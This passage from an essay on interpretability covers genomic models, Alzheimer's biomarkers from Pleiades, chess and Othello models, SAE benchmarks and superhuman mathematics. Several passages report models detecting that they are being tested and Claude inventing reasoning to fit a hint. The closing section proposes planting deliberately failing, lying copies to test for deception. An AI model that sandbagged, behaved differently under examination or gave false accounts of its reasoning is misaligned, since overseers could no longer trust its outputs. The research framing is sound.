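In the same study, the DNA models that Lindsey and colleagues tested marked 305 regions that the reference data didn't list as prophages. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and classed 22 as likely viruses and 92 as possible ones. Most of the rest had only weak signs of a virus or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. So the reference data has gaps, but most disagreements with it are not clear discoveries.

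*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared SAE features with Evo 2's ordinary activations on a wider range of human DNA annotations. The SAE features were more interpretable in 42 of 55 evaluations, and 26 of them reached an F1 score above 0.7. Features from the middle layers did especially well, and training the SAE on several species and longer stretches of DNA also helped. As with InterPLM, the SAE may score higher partly because it offers more candidates than the ordinary activations do. The benchmark uses known annotations, so it can't measure how well SAEs find anything new.

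*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Of the model's 82,525 active sparse autoencoder features, 52.4% matched something in at least one of five biological databases. But the features contained little information about how genes control one another, which is what biologists most want to know.

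Laboratory experiments have so far tested Evo 2's outputs more than its features. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the *Nature* version of the study, reports experiments on DNA designed partly with Evo 2 so that chosen parts would be open to the cell's machinery. The experiments confirmed the designed patterns. But other models that predict this openness guided the design, so the success doesn't show that anyone has interpreted Evo 2 correctly.

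### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that it had found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model made by the AI company Prima Mente. Like the grandmaster study in chess, this was an attempt to turn a model's knowledge into something people can use, but here the markers could be tested in patients.

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. Inside a cell, DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut the DNA between spools. Many fragments are therefore about 167 letters long, the length that goes around one spool plus a short connecting piece. Fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help control genes and differ between cell types.

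Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, on human DNA with these marks included. The largest version has 7 billion parameters. A classifier combines Pleiades' activations for many DNA fragments from one person and predicts whether that person has Alzheimer's disease. The training group had 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the search:

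1. Probes on Pleiades' last layer could read a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were worse at telling where in the genome it came from.
2. The researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to find the features that mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
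3. To see whether length alone was enough, they calculated seven measures of it in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training group.
4. They built a simple logistic regression from these 11 measures and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
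|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

*BioByte 146*, from the newsletter Decoding Bio, reports a score of about 0.82 to 0.83 for the full Pleiades classifier. The simple models seem to come close, but the newsletter doesn't state whether that score comes from the same 25 people.

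Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier work on Alzheimer's disease had concentrated on it. The unexpected result is some evidence that the method doesn't just confirm what researchers expect. But with only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap, so the results don't show that length works better than methylation. A similar score also doesn't prove that the simple model and Pleiades use the same information. Goodfire could check whether the two models misdiagnose the same people, or report how far the full classifier's accuracy falls without the nine features.

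### How new the finding is

Researchers were already using fragment length to look for cancer. Goodfire acknowledges this and claims only that nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's disease.

An earlier paper, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, reports no significant difference in median fragment length between 35 patients (167 letters) and 35 controls (165 letters). This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because Goodfire ranked the regions of the genome against one another within each person. A patient can have a normal median but unusually short fragments in a few regions.

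Fragment length also changes in other conditions. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found that, in the parts of the genome it compared, stroke patients had relatively more fragments of 300 to 400 letters and fewer of 75 to 250 than healthy people. Goodfire tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. The company takes this as a sign that the markers may be specific to Alzheimer's disease. But a classifier that had learned some quirk of the original samples would also fail on a different dataset.

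Such quirks are a serious concern because how a blood sample is handled affects the fragments in it. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the type of tube, the delay before processing and repeated freezing among the causes. Ranking regions within each person should remove a change that affects all the fragments equally. It may not remove the effect of a delay, during which white blood cells in some tubes break down and add their own DNA. Some of Goodfire's 11 measures come from regions linked to immune cells, so they could be sensitive to this added DNA. The result in the second group of people makes a handling error less likely, but 25 people are too few to rule it out.

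Goodfire acknowledges that the analysis shows what drives the model's predictions but can't establish whether fragment length reflects the disease or the way the samples were collected.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer, advertises Goodfire's interpretability platform, and says that experimental validation is under way. Prima Mente wants to sell diagnostics. According to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with 89% success, or 97% when combined with protein markers such as pTau-217. Those figures are for the full model and don't validate the 11 length measures. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes Prima Mente's training data as proprietary, which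 makes the work harder for outsiders to repeat.

### What clinical confirmation would need

A proper trial would fix the 11 measures and the cut-off for a positive result before anyone saw the new data. It would also need roughly 16 times as many people, or 400, to reduce the uncertainty from about ±0.2 to ±0.05, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Clinics would have to handle all the samples the same way, and doctors would have to confirm the diagnoses without using the blood test. The trial should include people who have had strokes or have other kinds of dementia, because doctors need to tell these patients apart from those with Alzheimer's disease.

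GEN reports that Prima Mente is running a study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. If the company keeps suitable samples, it could also test the simple classifier on them. The most useful comparison would be with the existing pTau-217 blood test, since a new marker that adds nothing to it would be of little use to doctors.

Showing that interpretability helped would require a separate comparison, in which another team chose markers from the same data using only published research, without access to Pleiades. Fragment length was already well known from cancer research, so that team might have tried it anyway. If the team found equally good markers just as quickly, looking inside the model would have added little.

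Even a successful trial wouldn't explain why the fragments differ. Biologists would still have to find out which cells the fragments come from and whether the disease changes how those cells die or how enzymes cut their DNA.

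## What specialist models can and cannot show about general AI

Safety researchers study chess and protein models partly as stand-ins for general ones. They argue roughly that interpretability tools have produced correct accounts of networks that surpass people in one domain, and that superhuman ability makes a network hard to study in much the same way in every domain. By this reasoning, the tools should also work on a general model, at least for tasks where it surpasses the people examining it.

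The claim about the tools is only partly true, because several of the inspected networks aren't superhuman without search and most accounts of how they work are incomplete. The claim that the difficulty is the same everywhere depends on how specialist and general models differ. Success on specialist models is weak evidence about general models if specialist models are easier to interpret for reasons unrelated to skill, and failure is weak evidence if they are harder.

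### What makes specialist models easier

A chess network's input has a fixed format. Leela's row of activations for h4 corresponds to h4 in every position, so Jenner and colleagues could average the effects of patching over thousands of puzzles. In a language model, the twelfth token may be a verb in one prompt and a digit in the next. Researchers often handle this by building prompts from a single template, which limits their findings to a narrow kind of sentence.

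Leela's output is also small, just one move from a single pass. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies of language models look at the prediction of one token, although people use these models to write long answers. A model that proves a theorem may write many thousands of tokens, and each pass can use what earlier passes wrote. In this respect it resembles AlphaZero with its tree search more than AlphaZero's network alone, and a study of one pass would miss what the model works out over many passes.

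The intermediate text is at least in words, but it may not describe the model's actual computation. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude a wrong hint about a hard maths problem, they found it inventing steps that agreed with the hint.

Engines can check the moves of chess and Go programs, and laboratories can test predictions about proteins. Most of what a general model does, such as giving advice or planning a project, has no such check.

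Specialist models may differ most from general ones in having no incentive to mislead the researchers who examine them. Leela can't distinguish an experiment from a game. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's study of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his team's work. None of the chess, Go or protein experiments tests whether interpretability tools still work on a model that behaves differently when it is being examined.

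### What makes them harder

Unlike AlphaZero and protein models, language models learn from text that people wrote, so they probably represent many concepts that researchers already know. If researchers can find the concept of king safety in AlphaZero, which trained without human games, they should have less trouble finding familiar concepts in a language model. They can also ask a language model questions, which they can't do with AlphaZero.

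This advantage is probably smallest on tasks where models surpass humans. A model that outperforms mathematicians, for example, has presumably learned something that wasn't in their papers. Developers also train language models by rewarding correct answers, and skills learned this way, like AlphaZero's, need not follow human methods.

Researchers use mostly the same tools on specialist and general models. Probing and activation patching were enough to detect look-ahead in Leela, although Jenner had expected to need new techniques. Researchers also took the logit lens and transcoders from work on language models and applied them to chess models. The chess results therefore test the tools used on general models, although under easier conditions.

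### Board games as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also used board games to improve tools for interpreting language models. Nobody has a list of the features a language model contains, so it is hard to tell whether one SAE is better than another. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using two small language models trained on games written as lists of moves. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Researchers know the board position after every move, although the models are never given it.

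The researchers trained over 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes a list *G* of facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the feature that best matches each one:

coverage = (1 / |*G*|) Σ max F1(feature, *g*), summed over all facts *g* in *G*

If the best matches for three facts had F1 scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the coverage would be 0.5. For the other score, board reconstruction, the researchers used 1,000 games to find features that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision. They then tried to rebuild the boards in 1,000 other games from those features alone.

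| Score | Linear probe | Best SAE, trained network | Best SAE, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The probes could recover almost the whole board from the activations, so the activations held the information in a simple form. The SAEs recovered much of it, but seldom with one feature per fact. Reconstruction is higher than coverage probably because many features each detect a narrow arrangement of pieces, and several together can reveal a fact that none tracks alone. Someone who examines features one at a time in an unfamiliar domain could therefore miss concepts that the network represents simply.

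These benchmarks measured how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover facts that people already know, so they couldn't test whether SAEs can discover unfamiliar concepts. The two models also weren't built to play well.

### Whether the rankings held on language models

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used eight measures to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types, most of them on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Its main results include no direct comparison with the board-game scores, but readers can still check whether the two main lessons from the board games held.

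One lesson was that the p-annealing training method improves on the standard SAE. It penalises Σ *f*ᵢᵖ rather than the sum of the feature strengths *f*ᵢ, and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the active features. This lesson mostly held. The standard SAE did worse than every other type, including the p-annealed one, on five of the eight measures, although some standard SAEs with many active features were the best at matching a concept to a single feature.

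The other lesson, that larger dictionaries are better, held only in part. Larger dictionaries rebuilt the activations more accurately and had features that were easier to describe. But for most types of SAE, they also had more "absorption", in which a feature misses some of the cases it appears to cover because narrower features respond to those instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S might respond to only 95% of them. Larger dictionaries also did worse on a test called spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers train a classifier on data in which, say, profession and gender go together, then remove a few gender features and check whether the classifier gets better at judging profession.

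The rankings don't even carry over reliably from one language model to another. The Matryoshka SAE, a newer type that learns broad and narrow features together, removed spurious correlations better than the others in Gemma, but not in the much smaller Pythia. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts like professions too weakly for a fair test.

Some measures of SAE quality are unreliable too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores for spurious correlation removal can fall as an SAE trains for longer, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse. The rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 for SAEs of very different types, but only 0.08 for SAEs that differed in a single setting. So some of the disagreement between board-game and language-model results may come from the language-model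 benchmark.

Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to test which measures track the real quality of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two measures couldn't be tested this way because they need real language. Board-game models also have a known ground truth, but their activations come from trained networks, so they may remain useful for checking SAEs even if the rankings they produce don't transfer.

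### Rules inside OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT also shows how much of a model can remain unexplained even when people fully understand its task. It predicts legal moves in Othello, a game whose rules fit on one page.

The network used an ordinary concept to represent the board, but the first labels didn't match it, so an early result could easily have been mistaken for evidence of an alien representation. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty had error rates above 20%, although more complex probes did well. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes became over 99% accurate from the end of layer 4.

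In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the model's neurons as rules. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree to predict its activation from the board and the last move. A typical rule might be that a certain square is empty, the next one along a diagonal holds an opponent's piece, and the one after that holds the player's own. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

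When the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with the decision trees that described them, OthelloGPT still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons reduced its accuracy much more. The replacement comes close to Gabriel Goh's standard, in which a readable version replaces the original without loss, but it covers only part of the network.

The researchers also turned off neurons whose rules describe one way of making a square legal, such as a diagonal capture. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that capture was available, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different capture made the same move legal. The rules are therefore good guides to what the neurons do, but in most positions the network still predicted the move without them.

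More than half of the neurons in layer 5 didn't fit a simple rule. Some may follow rules too long for the trees to capture, and others may take part in computations spread over many neurons. A general model is far larger, and nobody has the rules for most of its tasks, so it would be optimistic to expect the same methods to explain it more completely.

### Two views of what specialist models are for

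Jenner considers the look-ahead work scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety", and stresses that the other researchers may disagree. One reason for this view is that Jenner knows of no compelling safety use for a vague, high-level understanding of a network. Researchers may be able to use a probe to find a part of a model that matters for safety without understanding the larger algorithm.

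Leela's look-ahead may also differ from the kind of search that worries safety researchers, which is a general-purpose search with its goal stored in one place, so that changing the goal would redirect the whole system. Leela may compare lines of play using chess-specific shortcuts without representing the aim of winning anywhere, and Jenner thinks it is unlikely to contain a search that could be redirected. Fully explaining its look-ahead might therefore teach researchers little about the dangerous kind.

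These are good reasons to doubt that Leela is a model of a scheming AI, but they don't rule out using it to test whether interpretability tools work on a superhuman player.

Orgad and colleagues see more value in superhuman models, because interpretability can pass a model's knowledge on to people. They cite the grandmaster study as one of relatively few cases where researchers proposed a concrete use for an interpretability result and tested it. But they want researchers to compare interpretability with simpler methods, which the grandmaster study didn't do.

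*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that trains small models on mathematical data, interprets them, turns the patterns it finds into conjectures and looks for counterexamples. The agent worked on five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics and proved new theorems on four of them.

It is less clear how much the interpretation contributed. One of the problems is to find Schubert structure constants, whole numbers that count certain geometric arrangements, by counting simpler objects. Here the trained networks led the agent to a condition that mathematicians already knew. The new theorems came from searching for difficult examples and from direct computation, and for one theorem a person had to redirect the agent. SAE features also did no better than random combinations of the same activations, with AUROCs of 0.9854 and 0.9855, although scores that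 high leave little room for a difference.

A controlled comparison found that evidence from interventions helped an agent choose the right parts of a network and led to mathematical rules that generalised better. This supports the hope that people can learn from specialist models, but the agent doing the interpreting was a general model. OpenAI has since settled a conjecture on which PatternMiner had made only partial progress.

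### General models that surpass the experts

In 2026, general models passed human experts in parts of mathematics and cryptography, so researchers no longer have to rely only on specialist models as stand-ins. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard describes how hard it has been for people to gain any understanding from the 166-page proof.

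The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November is even less readable. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, it is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The organisation that develops Lean checked the proof and has full confidence in it.

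Like an engine in chess, Lean can establish that a mathematical result is right, but not how the model found it. It also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying explanation matches the Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code and found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

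Readers also can't use the quality of the writing to judge whether an explanation is right. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao observes that poor mathematicians used to write mathematics poorly too, so readers knew to be careful, and that AI has removed this signal. An AI-written explanation of a network's activations would have the same problem.

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude improved a lower bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic also released detailed transcripts and Claude's own explanation of how it reached the result. The transcripts and explanation show which ideas Claude wrote down, but not which internal representations led to them.

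As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no published study of a general model's internals on a task where it surpasses human experts. The findings of such a study might also be hard to understand. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that, in a celebrated success with a toy model, the model's workings made sense only to people who knew the right mathematics. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic, for example, use Fourier features, and someone unfamiliar with Fourier analysis would probably have seen only odd wave patterns. The mathematics needed to understand a frontier result may not exist yet.

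### The nearest existing test

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest design, which is a competition. Entrants receive an olympiad-level maths problem, a language model that solves it and a way of varying the problem, such as changing the side lengths of a triangle. They predict whether the model will still be right on most of the variations. A short program written for each problem calculates the correct answers.

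The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations at the end of the question was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The stated uncertainties are about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may be little better than chance.

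The competition has a prediction about new behaviour and an independent check, both of which a fair test needs. But expert mathematicians can solve these problems, so the examiners aren't outmatched. Entrants can also win without explaining anything. For example, a model's confidence may predict its mistakes quite well without showing why it makes them.

### A direct test on a general model

A stricter test could keep this structure and use problems that the examiners can't solve. It would need hundreds of related problems with answers that a program can check, because an explanation of a single famous theorem's proof leaves no new cases to predict. Schubert structure constants might be suitable, since software can calculate them but mathematicians have no general counting rule for them. If a general model could tell which ones are zero without running software, it might be using a rule that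 nobody knows.

The test could go like this:

1. Researchers keep the problems that the model solves and a weaker model doesn't, as Jenner and colleagues did with chess puzzles. This directs attention to whatever makes the stronger model better.
2. Examiners study the model's activations on half of these problems. They write down which representations matter and what each one stands for.
3. Before anyone runs the model on new problems, including some that it may fail, the examiners predict where it will go wrong and how its answers will change if someone alters a particular representation.
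4. A separate team runs the model, makes the alterations and checks the answers with software.
5. Other people make the same predictions using only the model's written reasoning and its past answers. If they do equally well, looking inside the model added nothing.

The written explanation matters as much as the score. Someone who has never seen the model should be able to make the same predictions from the explanation and, if it describes a real mathematical rule, solve some of the problems too. A probe could pass the prediction test without enabling anyone to do this, and the researchers would then have located the knowledge but not interpreted it.

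This version still assumes an honest model. To test for deception, developers could add copies trained to fail on certain problems and give false reasons for failing, without telling the examiners which copies these are. This would resemble the auditing game of Olah's team, except that the examiners couldn't spot the faults by solving the problems themselves.

The main practical obstacle is access. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues note, and companies keep those of their strongest models private. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run the test themselves or give outside researchers access. Other researchers could run it on an open model as soon as one surpasses the experts on a suitable set of problems.
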